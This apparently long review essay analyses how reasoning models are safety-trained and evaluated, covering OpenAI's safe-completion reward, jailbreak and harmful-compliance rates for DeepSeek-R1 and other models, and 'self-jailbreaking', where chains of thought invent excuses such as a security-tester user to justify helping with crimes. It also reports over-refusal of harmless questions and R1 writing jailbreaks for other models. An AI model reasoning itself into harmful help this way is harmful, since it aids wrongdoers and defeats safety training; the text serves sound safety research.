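| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
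| Full help, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Partial help, no violation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Fuller help, minor violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores stops a model from making up for a dangerous answer by being very helpful. If OpenAI averaged them instead, full unsafe help would score 0.50, almost as much as a bare refusal at 0.55. Multiplying also gives a good refusal a higher score than a bare one, and partial help a higher score than either.

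More surprisingly, the answer with a minor violation in the last row earns a higher reward than the one with none, because its extra helpfulness outweighs its lower safety score. With these helpfulness scores, the violating answer earns more whenever its safety score is above 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If the model learned to write a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.8, that threshold would rise to 0.89 and the safe answer would earn more. The reward therefore allows mild violations by design, but allows fewer as the safe alternatives improve. OpenAI hasn't published its actual scores, so nobody outside the company can tell how often a violating answer earns the higher reward.

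A reasonable argument for this tolerance is that, across many borderline requests, a pass-or-fail score pushes a model towards saying too little, which is the over-refusal that OpenAI wanted to reduce. Suppose the fuller answer has a 40% chance of getting the minor-violation score of 0.8 and otherwise gets full marks for safety. Its expected reward is about 0.83. If any violation scored zero, the expected reward would be 0.54, and the model would do better to give the partial answer.

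*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) takes the stricter approach. It describes a model that grades answers as safe, controversial or unsafe, and an experiment that used these grades as a reward for training Qwen3-4B, a small model with a thinking mode. The simpler of the two rewards treated controversial answers the same as unsafe ones. Optimising for safety alone risks producing a model that refuses everything, so the second reward also took helpfulness and a low refusal rate into account.

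OpenAI's scale has a weakness at the bottom, where it stops at zero. Suppose a detailed answer earns 1.0 if the safety model accepts it and 0 if the safety model finds a severe violation. Its expected reward beats the safe partial answer's 0.6 as long as the chance of a severe violation is below 40%, whether the violation would help a fraudster or someone building a biological weapon. Under the decision rule, a grave request was worth answering only if the chance of bad intent was below 1%, because the expected harm could far exceed the benefit. A reward that can't fall below zero can't reflect harm that large, and in the table a severe violation scores only 0.10 less than a bare refusal.

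OpenAI can compensate by making the safety model stricter on the most dangerous subjects. Besides training, it uses separate classifiers that monitor the larger GPT-5.6 models in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

Yuan and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's announcement that the penalties grow with the severity of the policy infraction, which isn't the same as the severity of the harm. A definite violation scores 0 even if the harm is small, so the scale mixes how harmful an answer is with how clearly it breaks the policy. Intermediate scores also require the hardest judgements. The two judge models compared in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* agreed only weakly on harmful compliance in borderline answers. A reward model that is equally unsure would give noisy rewards in the range where the tolerance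 matters most.

### How OpenAI tested it

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a small reasoning model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both versions had the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training. The second comparison was between two models released to users, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family), which differ in far more than their safety training.

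All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times each. About two thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest concerned hate, sexual content and sensitive information. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each answer broke the relevant policy, and graded the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The classification tended to be cautious, so some prompts in the malicious group were arguably dual-use.

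GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 in all three groups, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on the other two groups. The method should help most on dual-use requests, because refusal training already works fairly well when the user's purpose is obvious.

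In the controlled pair, helpfulness scores rose slightly on benign and dual-use requests, but by more than a point on malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with some safety education scores 2, and an answer with useful alternatives scores 3. Replacing "I can't help with that" with a reason and a suggestion therefore adds a point or two almost automatically. This change in how the model declines may well be an improvement for the user, but it doesn't mean that the model got better at finding safe help for difficult cases. The smaller gain on dual-use requests is better evidence that the model improved at this.

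In one controlled comparison, on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the refusal version. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably low in severity, judging by the severity grades for malicious requests in general. This result is unsurprising given the reward, because training penalizes minor violations lightly, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives has more room for them than a one-sentence refusal, which can hardly break a policy.

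A reasoning model graded the harmfulness of each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad and how likely the harm would be. This grader didn't see OpenAI's policy. The safe-completion models' unsafe answers were more often graded negligible or low, in both comparisons and for all three kinds of request.

The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risk, most of them dangerous if a model answered in full detail. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high). GPT-5 Thinking also gave unsafe answers less often than o3, so moderate- and high-harm answers made up a smaller share of all its answers too, which a rise in mild violations alone would not explain. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was about equal, and the safe-completion version scored roughly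 half a point higher for helpfulness.

This is good evidence that the reward does what OpenAI designed it to do, which is to make the worst answers less harmful. It doesn't establish that the model scales its compliance to the severity of the request. A model's unsafe answers could become less harmful on every kind of request without the model being any more careful with the most dangerous ones. Yuan and colleagues did not rank the requests themselves by severity, so their results can't rule this out.

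OpenAI also had people review answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had produced which. They rated both answers for safety from 0 to 3 and chose the more helpful one. They used their own judgement because OpenAI didn't show them its policy.

| | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
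|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The safety gains are statistically significant but small, especially in the controlled pair, where the average rating rose by 0.06. The gains in helpfulness are much larger. The share of answers that reviewers rated plainly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which supports the claim that the worst failures decreased most. Reviewers also favoured the safe-completion models when asked which answer better balanced helping and avoiding harm.

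OpenAI designed all of these tests, and its own models did most of the grading. The safety reward in training and the main safety grade in testing both measured compliance with OpenAI's policy, so a model trained on that reward should get good safety grades. The severity grader and the human reviewers worked without the policy, so their agreement with the main results is some evidence that those results reflect more than compliance with it. The reviewers had a good record on office and professional tasks, but they may not have been able to tell whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone poison people.

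### How much the reasoning contributed

Both versions in the controlled pair write a chain of thought before answering, so its presence can't explain the difference between them. The difference must come from the new fine-tuning examples and the new reward, possibly together with the revised policy. The comparison doesn't separate these effects, because safe-completion training changes the examples and the reward at the same time.

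Yuan and colleagues suggest that the safe-completion version handles unclear intent better because it reasons explicitly about how to build a safe answer. That is plausible, and GPT-5's chain of thought on the pyrotechnics prompt is consistent with it. But testing whether the reward works without this reasoning would require a second pair of models with the same two kinds of safety training and no chain of thought.

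OpenAI did release results that resemble half of that experiment. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that all GPT-5 models had safe-completion training, including gpt-5-main, the fast chat model that succeeded GPT-4o. On difficult prompts drawn from real use, gpt-5-main was significantly safer than GPT-4o on both violent and non-violent illicit requests. OpenAI attributes the improvement to safe-completion training, which it believes helped the model handle ambiguous intent. If that is right, the method gives some of its benefit even to a model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

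The same tests found that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the exploitative answers and judged that they broke the policy but were low in severity. This is again the kind of failure that the reward penalizes least. gpt-5-main also differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides its safety training, so the cause of both the gains and the losses is uncertain.

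Jailbreaks show a different pattern. On disguised requests about non-violent crime, the models gave the following shares of safe answers:

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.937 (GPT-4o) | 0.934 (gpt-5-main) |
| Reasoning model | 0.985 (o3) | 0.995 (GPT-5 Thinking) |

The new training made no visible difference to the chat model, and both reasoning models did much better than both chat models. This suggests that resistance to tricks depends more on the reasoning, or on some other difference between OpenAI's reasoning and chat models, while the handling of ambiguous requests depends more on the reward. The table can't prove this because the four models are different products.

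### Evidence from later models

OpenAI still uses meaningful facilitation as a standard. In the jailbreak tests for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, an answer scores worse if it would meaningfully help someone do harm. OpenAI has also extended its safe-completion tests beyond what Astra writes to the actions it takes when it uses other software.

OpenAI tried to predict how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce violations in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply for each, and labeled the results with an automatic grader. It predicted about the same overall rate of violations as for GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Violations are evidently rare in ordinary use, but these figures count trivial and serious violations equally.

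*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a more demanding test from outside OpenAI, uses 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Each answer's score is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, as in OpenAI's reward, except that safety can only be 0 or 1. An answer with a minor violation, like the one that scored highest in the worked example, scores 0 if the grader calls it unsafe.

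GPT-5.4 had the highest average of the 20 models, scoring 0.56 across the three versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed at 0.50, and the average for all models was 0.42. A perfect score isn't realistic, because there is little useful help to give on a malicious request. On the dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63. Safe-completion training hasn't solved the problem it was designed for, although the highest-scoring model had it.

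Brittleness like o3's on the pyrotechnics prompts is still common. When Uppaal and colleagues gave the models five wordings of the same dual-use request, the answers were all safe in 53% of cases, all unsafe in 21%, and mixed in 25%. GPT-5.4's score varied by 0.27 between wordings on average, but by only 0.08 when they counted only its safe answers. Its safe answers are about equally useful across wordings, and most of the variation comes from answers switching between safe and unsafe.

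They also questioned whether leaving out detail makes an answer safe. They sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by approach and calculated how often each was unsafe, averaged over the models:

| Approach | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General answer on the topic requested | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

General answers did no better than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a general answer can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. If so, OpenAI's definition of a safe-completion as high-level guidance is only partly right, and a model should change the task rather than just make its answer less specific. GPT-5 did this when it offered a circuit template and a list of questions for the manufacturer.

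Some of the 58% may reflect different standards, because OpenAI's policy deliberately allows general information about wrongdoing and the grader in this test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wasn't applying that policy. Models may also give general answers to the riskier prompts, which would make the approach look worse than it is. The grading of dual-use answers was also imprecise. On a sample of Llama 3.3 answers, the automatic harm grades differed from the human ones by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while the human graders differed from one another by 0.56.

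Uppaal and colleagues' follow-up test is the most informative about the role of reasoning. They took the dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely, showed it only the prompts, and asked whether each called for an unrestricted answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models usually chose the unrestricted answer, so they had missed the danger. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could identify the right kind of response when asked, even though it had given unsafe detail when answering the same prompts.

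## Open reasoning models with little safety training

OpenAI trained its reasoning models on safety rules, so their results can't show what reasoning does in a model with little safety training. Open-weight models are better for studying this. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run the model without the developer's filters. The best-studied example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

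Several research groups found R1 less safe than OpenAI's reasoning models, and some found it less safe than DeepSeek's own chat model. These results support the view that reasoning ability lowers safety when safety training doesn't keep up. Training a model to solve hard problems might make it less likely to refuse, and better problem-solving might make its help more useful to a wrongdoer when it does comply (a higher *u* in the decision rule).

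### The safety training R1 received

DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward model trained to distinguish safe from unsafe answers, using 106,000 prompts with labelled, model-written answers. The labels didn't record severity, so they didn't train the reward model to score a catastrophic answer lower than a mildly bad one. Each general prompt belonged to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and R1 received only the matching reward, so it got no reward for being useful on a safety prompt.

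DeepSeek applied these rewards briefly. The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and included general prompts only in the last 400, because longer training against reward models can teach a model to exploit their flaws. The safety reward covered both the answer and the chain of thought, although Guan and colleagues had deliberately avoided rewarding the chain of thought. DeepSeek does not describe teaching R1 the text of a content policy.

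### The gap to o3-mini

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared R1 with four other models: V3, DeepSeek's chat model, which is built on the same base as R1; Meta's Llama 3.3; R1-70b, which is Llama 3.3 after distillation from R1; and OpenAI's o3-mini.

The largest test contained 5,694 requests that break government regulations or company policies. Other tests asked for help with cyberattacks or tried to get the model to misuse a tool that runs code. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted an answer as safe only if nothing in it helped the malicious request. In the phishing test, the model played an attacker talking to another model that played the victim, and it passed only if it never attempted the attack.

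| Errors (%) | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers: laws and company policies | 47.1 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 48.4 | 29.9 |
| Unsafe answers: cyberattacks | 72.9 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 19.1 |
| Unsafe answers: misuse of a code tool | 29.6 | 56.8 | 17.8 | 50.4 | 4.6 |
| Phishing attempted | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
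| Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

o3-mini made far fewer unsafe errors than R1, at the cost of refusing 7.2% of harmless questions instead of 4.0%. Since o3-mini is a reasoning model too, a chain of thought can't by itself explain R1's failures. OpenAI had trained o3-mini with both stages of deliberative alignment, which makes safety training the obvious candidate. But the two models share neither a base nor a developer, and Zhou and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose all of its safety mechanisms. Some of o3-mini's advantage could come from filters outside the model.

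The two chat models also did badly. Llama 3.3 attempted phishing in 96% of conversations and V3 in all of them, so R1 did not start with a high standard of safety for reasoning to erode. The jailbreak figures look poor for all the models, but they may be somewhat inflated because the dataset mixes harmful prompts with benign ones written in jailbreak form.

### What distillation does to a safety-trained model

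The comparison between Llama 3.3 and R1-70b is the cleanest in the study because both start from the same weights. DeepSeek made R1-70b by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. R1-70b was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests of direct harmful requests. The difference was small for cyberattacks but large for the code tool, where unsafe answers nearly doubled.

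Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning damaged Llama 3.3's existing safety training, an effect that earlier research had found even when the new training data was harmless. In their tests, jailbreaks worked on R1-70b less often than on Llama 3.3 (74.6% against 82.1%), which is an exception to their conclusion that distillation lowers safety in every test. R1-70b also did better on hateful and toxic content, by 11 percentage points.

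Distillation taught Llama 3.3 to reason before answering, but it also changed the weights that held the model's earlier safety training. A useful control would be Llama 3.3 fine-tuned on the same questions and answers without the reasoning chains. If that model lost as much safety as R1-70b, the fine-tuning would explain the loss rather than the reasoning.

The result also may not apply to the rest of the R1 family. Of the six models DeepSeek distilled, only the 70-billion-parameter one started from an instruction-tuned model. The others started from base or mathematics models, which had much less safety training to lose. If those models are unsafe, it is more likely because they never learned to be safe than because distillation undid their safety training.

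### More useful answers to harmful requests

Counting unsafe answers doesn't distinguish a vague hint from a working plan. Zhou and colleagues therefore took requests that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and had two reward models rate how helpful the answers were. The reasoning models R1 and R1-70b scored higher overall than V3 and Llama 3.3, respectively. Limiting the comparison to shared failures was sensible, because the models' unsafe answers might otherwise have been to different requests.

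The ratings are less convincing than the design. Reward models learn to rate ordinary answers, and the reasoning models wrote longer and more structured ones. A tidy layout could raise the score without helping a criminal. The phishing test comes closer to measuring real harm, because it rated how well each model persuaded, built rapport and argued. On a scale from 0 to 5, the averages were 2.89 for R1, 2.17 for V3, 1.96 for R1-70b and 1.61 for Llama 3.3. (Llama 3.3 was also the grader.)

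Each reasoning model again scored higher than its non-reasoning partner. But V3, which doesn't use chain of thought, scored higher than R1-70b, which does. General ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as reasoning. DeepSeek itself warns that R1's reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable, so there is little dispute about the direction of the effect.

### Harm in the chain of thought

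R1 shows its chain of thought to the user, and the chain can contain unsafe content that the answer leaves out. When Zhou and colleagues judged R1's chains by the same standard as its answers, 61.1% of the chains in the code-tool test were unsafe, compared with 50.4% of the answers. On requests that break laws and policies, the rates were closer, at 51.5% for chains and 48.4% for answers. For both R1 and R1-70b, the chains were less safe than the answers on all four tests where the researchers compared them.

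In one example, a user asks how to get into the United Nations' computer networks. R1's chain of thought includes phishing emails and a route through an outside supplier, followed by a note that this is illegal. The answer is a one-line refusal, but anyone who reads the chain already has the ideas. In milder cases, R1 identifies the danger early in the chain, looks for a harmless alternative and mentions related facts on the way, which is roughly what a good safe-completion requires.

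DeepSeek measured the same leak on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Without external filters, R1's safety score was 58.0% when DeepSeek scored only the final answer and 35.0% when it also scored the reasoning chain. On five other public tests, including the chain changed the score by at most 1.1 points. DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score largely to copyright-related requests, such as those for song lyrics. Some of the 23-point difference may therefore come from lyrics drafted in the chain, which are far less harmful than weapons instructions.

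### DeepSeek's own assessment

DeepSeek calls R1's inherent safety moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o as released in May 2024. It also wrote 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English, covering discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. A judge model sorted the answers into unsafe answers, safe answers that addressed the question and its risks, and bare rejections. DeepSeek then repeated the questions inside jailbreak templates. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results:

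| | Unsafe (%) | Rejected (%) | Unsafe with jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 |
| V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 |

R1 is comparable to GPT-4o on plain questions, but under jailbreaks it gave unsafe answers almost three times as often. The GPT-4o and o1 figures also reflect any filters OpenAI ran around those models, whereas the plain R1 row is for the model without filters.

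DeepSeek calls its external filter "risk control." A list of keywords flags suspicious conversations, V3 checks each flagged exchange against eleven written standards, and the system can then withdraw it. The filter cut R1's unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but raised rejections by 21.7 points, because it also removed safe answers, which made up the other 5 points. V3 also lost 5 points of safe answers.

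A filter of this kind can't supply a partial answer, and its standards don't rank harms. One standard forbids profanity, and another covers illegal gambling and the manufacture of weapons in the same sentence. The filter also runs only on DeepSeek's own service, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model without it, although DeepSeek recommends that developers add something similar.

### Whether R1 is less safe than V3

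The claim that reasoning made DeepSeek's models less safe depends mainly on comparing R1 with V3. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 was more likely than V3 to output harmful information, and that it could write jailbreaks that worked on other, safety-trained models.

The results of other tests differ in direction. One of these tests, in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) from BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, used updated versions of both models.

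| Unsafe answers (%) | V3, direct requests | R1, direct requests | V3, jailbreaks | R1, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (laws and policies) | 61.2 | 48.4 | 84.6 | 73.9 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 17.6 | 25.2 | 36.4 | 85.9 |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | 30.8 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 39.6 |

R1 was safer than V3 in the first set of tests and less safe in DeepSeek's. In FlagEval's tests, the two were about equally safe on direct requests, but R1 was much safer under jailbreaks. Differences between the jailbreaks probably explain part of this disagreement. DeepSeek attached 2,232 fixed templates to its questions at random, while FlagEval wrote and filtered 96 prompts. A chain of thought could help a model recognize some jailbreaks but lead it to follow others more thoroughly.

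Results in Chinese are also mixed. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models recognise risky content. R1 scored 71.4% and V3 84.2%, but R1 refused more of the risky questions (67.6% against 59.8%). The question format may partly explain R1's lower recognition score, because in one published example R1 recited the Chinese government's position instead of choosing an option.

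Absolute rates vary across tests even more than comparisons do. R1 gave no harmful answers to the risky questions in that Chinese test. Zhang and colleagues also cite researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, who found that R1 blocked none of the 50 HarmBench prompts they tried. A statement such as "R1 is unsafe 25% of the time" therefore means little unless the test is specified.

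Even a consistent safety gap between R1 and V3 wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models also differ in their safety training. DeepSeek built R1 by taking V3's base model, before any fine-tuning, and putting it through a new sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that R1 is less safe than V3 on cyberattack tasks and against DeepSeek's jailbreak templates.

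### Open models after R1

These results date from early 2025, and newer open models vary widely. The FlagEval team wrote 120 new harmful prompts, 20 in each of six categories, and measured how often each model gave harmful help. The table shows results for three of the categories, the average for all six, and results for jailbreaks. All the models used a chain of thought.

| Harmful help given (%) | Weapons and drugs | Cybercrime | Harassment | All 120 prompts | Jailbreaks |
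|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 40 | 75 | 0 | 30.0 | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, first version | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 5 | 20 | 0 | 9.2 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| **Closed** | | | | | |
| Grok-3-mini | 85 | 75 | 35 | 50.0 | 76.0 |
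| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 65 | 0 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

The FlagEval team concludes that open-weight reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable. That is true of DeepSeek's, but the table doesn't support it as a rule. The two worst models are closed, and the best is open. (With 120 prompts, a difference of 3 points is only four answers.)

Alibaba's Qwen3 models became better at reasoning and safer in the same update, which is evidence against the idea that better reasoning means less safety. The July version solved more of FlagEval's college problems than the first version and nearly twice as many of its ciphers (67% against 34%), while the rate of harmful help fell from 30.0% to 9.2%. FlagEval's data don't show what Alibaba changed.

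gpt-oss-120b is OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, and it separates "open" from "poorly trained in safety" better than any other. It gave harmful help on two of the 120 prompts and on no jailbreak, so publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model comply. It is tempting to credit training of the kind Guan and colleagues developed, since the developer is the same. FlagEval's results are silent on how OpenAI trained it, however, and the safety test contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused far too much would also have scored well.

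These models differ in what they do after recognizing danger, which is when self-jailbreaking occurs. A judge model classified R1's reasoning as showing awareness of possible controversy on all of the harmful prompts, and V3.1's on 99.2% of them. R1 still gave detailed harmful help in 31.9% of its answers and V3.1 in 19.2%. gpt-oss showed this awareness just as reliably but gave such help in about 5%.

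The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in security and performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluation compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Because gpt-oss is also an open model, this wasn't simply a comparison of open and closed models. "Security" here covers more than refusing harmful requests, and Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, described the finding as greater vulnerability to hacking.

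NIST's CAISI evaluated a newer open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the leading US models. Greater capability makes any safety failure more serious, because the model can give more useful help with harmful requests. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI calls the model's safeguards brittle and warns that developers can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

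Recent open models don't all err towards compliance, though. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in the biology tests by Weidener and colleagues.

### What safe-or-unsafe scores reveal about severity

Most of these studies can't show whether a model becomes more careful as the harm grows. Zhou and colleagues' standard counts any helpful information as unsafe, so it penalises the general overview that a safe-completion might properly contain. FlagEval's scoring formula can give partial marks for how specific and convincing an answer is, but every category score is a multiple of 5%, as 20 yes-or-no verdicts would produce.

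DeepSeek's scoring has a similar limit. In a test across 50 languages, DeepSeek gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and 0 for an unsafe answer. A model maximises its expected score by answering whenever the chance of an unsafe answer is below 20%, whether the question concerns insults or explosives.

The results by topic are more informative. R1-0528 gave harmful help on 8 of FlagEval's 20 prompts about weapons and drugs and on none of the 20 about harassment. For V3.1, the counts were 9 and 0. These gaps are unlikely to be chance, even with so few prompts. If weapons are the graver matter, the results are worrying, because the models helped more where the harm was more severe. However, topics are only a rough guide to severity, since a question about a recreational drug and one about a nerve agent would fall into the same category.

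DeepSeek's own questions point in the same direction. These are the unsafe rates without risk control:

| Unsafe answers (%) | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Ethics | 13.1 | 16.9 |
| Crime | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Harmful behaviour | 17.5 | 32.5 |

R1 was about as safe as V3 on discrimination and much less safe on crime and harmful behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1 as exceptionally good at handling crime questions. That claim is defensible with the filter, which lowers the unsafe rate to 6.6%, but without it R1 had the highest rate of any model in the comparison. The difference between categories fits R1's training, in which nothing pushed the model to be most careful where a mistake would do the most damage. This evidence is only suggestive, because "harmful behaviour" covers copyright infringement and trade secrets as well as murder.

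gpt-oss can't settle whether better safety training would produce a graded response. Both of its failures on the 120 prompts fell in FlagEval's general category, and it refused or deflected everything else. It would have earned the same score by weighing each harm or by refusing every request that looked dangerous.

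## How a chain of thought argues its way into compliance

In FlagEval's tests, DeepSeek-R1 often recognised that a request was dangerous and answered it anyway. Two groups of researchers have since read the chains of thought of open models to find out why, and found that the models often give themselves a reason to answer, such as a guess that the user is a student or a security tester. This self-jailbreaking matters for severity because a guess that justifies answering a mildly harmful request may be far too weak to justify answering a seriously harmful one.

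### Excuses that appear after training on mathematics and code

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models' developers had trained them to reason using harmless material, mostly mathematics, science and code, through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The models included three sizes of s1.1 (built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5), two of DeepSeek's R1 distillations, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and a Nemotron model from Nvidia.

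Each model received the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT without a jailbreak and could write up to 500 tokens of reasoning. GPT-5 graded only the answers, not the reasoning, from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert instructions), and any score above 1 counted as harmful. The reasoning models gave harmful answers between 60% and 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the corresponding models without reasoning training.

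The low threshold doesn't explain the result, at least for s1.1-7B. A vague but relevant answer scores 2, but about 90% of the answers in a hand-checked set of the model's self-jailbreaking cases scored 3, which means an accurate outline with some specific details.

The s1.1 models give a cleaner before-and-after comparison than the smaller R1 distillations, because they started from safety-trained chat models and were then trained on only about 1,000 worked problems. The smaller distillations had little safety training to lose, and Nvidia built the Nemotron model on one of them. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 problems for phrases that recur in the excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none, so the models did not copy their excuses from the reasoning examples.

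One request was for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. s1.1-7B's chain of thought begins with the statement that this is a serious crime and that care is needed. It then moves on to the possibility that the user is a security professional testing defences, or works for the shop and wants to protect it, though nothing in the request supports either idea. The answer gives instructions for recruiting an insider to fit skimming devices.

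GPT-5 also checked the chains sentence by sentence for places where the model recognised the harm and then rationalised helping. On 250 hand-labelled chains, it identified whether a chain contained such a sentence with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall. It found self-jailbreaking in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other failures must account for the rest.

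In the cases with excuses, the models usually still recognized that the request was harmful or illegal but no longer acted on that knowledge, so ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation. The chain of thought correctly identified the problem in more than 85% of these cases. When asked directly whether each StrongREJECT prompt was safe or unsafe, three of the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time.

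### What an excuse does inside the model

Yong and Bach also measured how these sentences affect the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each point in the text. They gave the Qwen model underlying s1.1-7B the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to treat every request as harmful or to treat every request as benign. They subtracted the average activity under one instruction from the average under the other to get a direction, then scored the activity of s1.1-7B by how far it lay along that direction. They did this for both perceived harmfulness and compliance. The two directions were nearly independent, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary chat models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

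In 102 hand-labelled cases from s1.1-7B, an excuse lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9 on average and raised compliance by 3.1, in units that have no everyday meaning. As a control, the researchers kept everything before the excuse unchanged and had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The replacement sentences changed perceived harmfulness by only 0.1 and compliance by −0.2.

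They sorted the excuses into six kinds, and all six had the same double effect:

| Excuse | Example | Perceived harmfulness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign intent | A plan for stealing card details is for a security tester | −4.1 | +2.8 |
| Hypothetical situation | A question about a deadlier pipe bomb is only a thought experiment | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Good outcome | Knowing how to incite religious hatred could help dissuade a friend | −3.3 | +3.2 |
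| Education | Instructions for silencing a pistol are for theoretical purposes | −3.1 | +3.5 |
| Fiction | Ways to torture a cat are for a story or game | −3.0 | +2.9 |
| Legal exception | Fake calls from the tax office may be lawful in the user's country | −1.9 | +2.6 |

In a hand count of 100 chains of thought from five models, the first three kinds were among the most common, though the mix varied by model.

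The researchers then pushed s1.1-7B's activity back towards "harmful" immediately after an excuse. The harder they pushed, the more often it refused. In one case, the model had been about to help build a white supremacist website, on the assumption that the user was curious or writing a story. After the push, its chain of thought shifted to the possibility that the user was planning something illegal, and the model refused.

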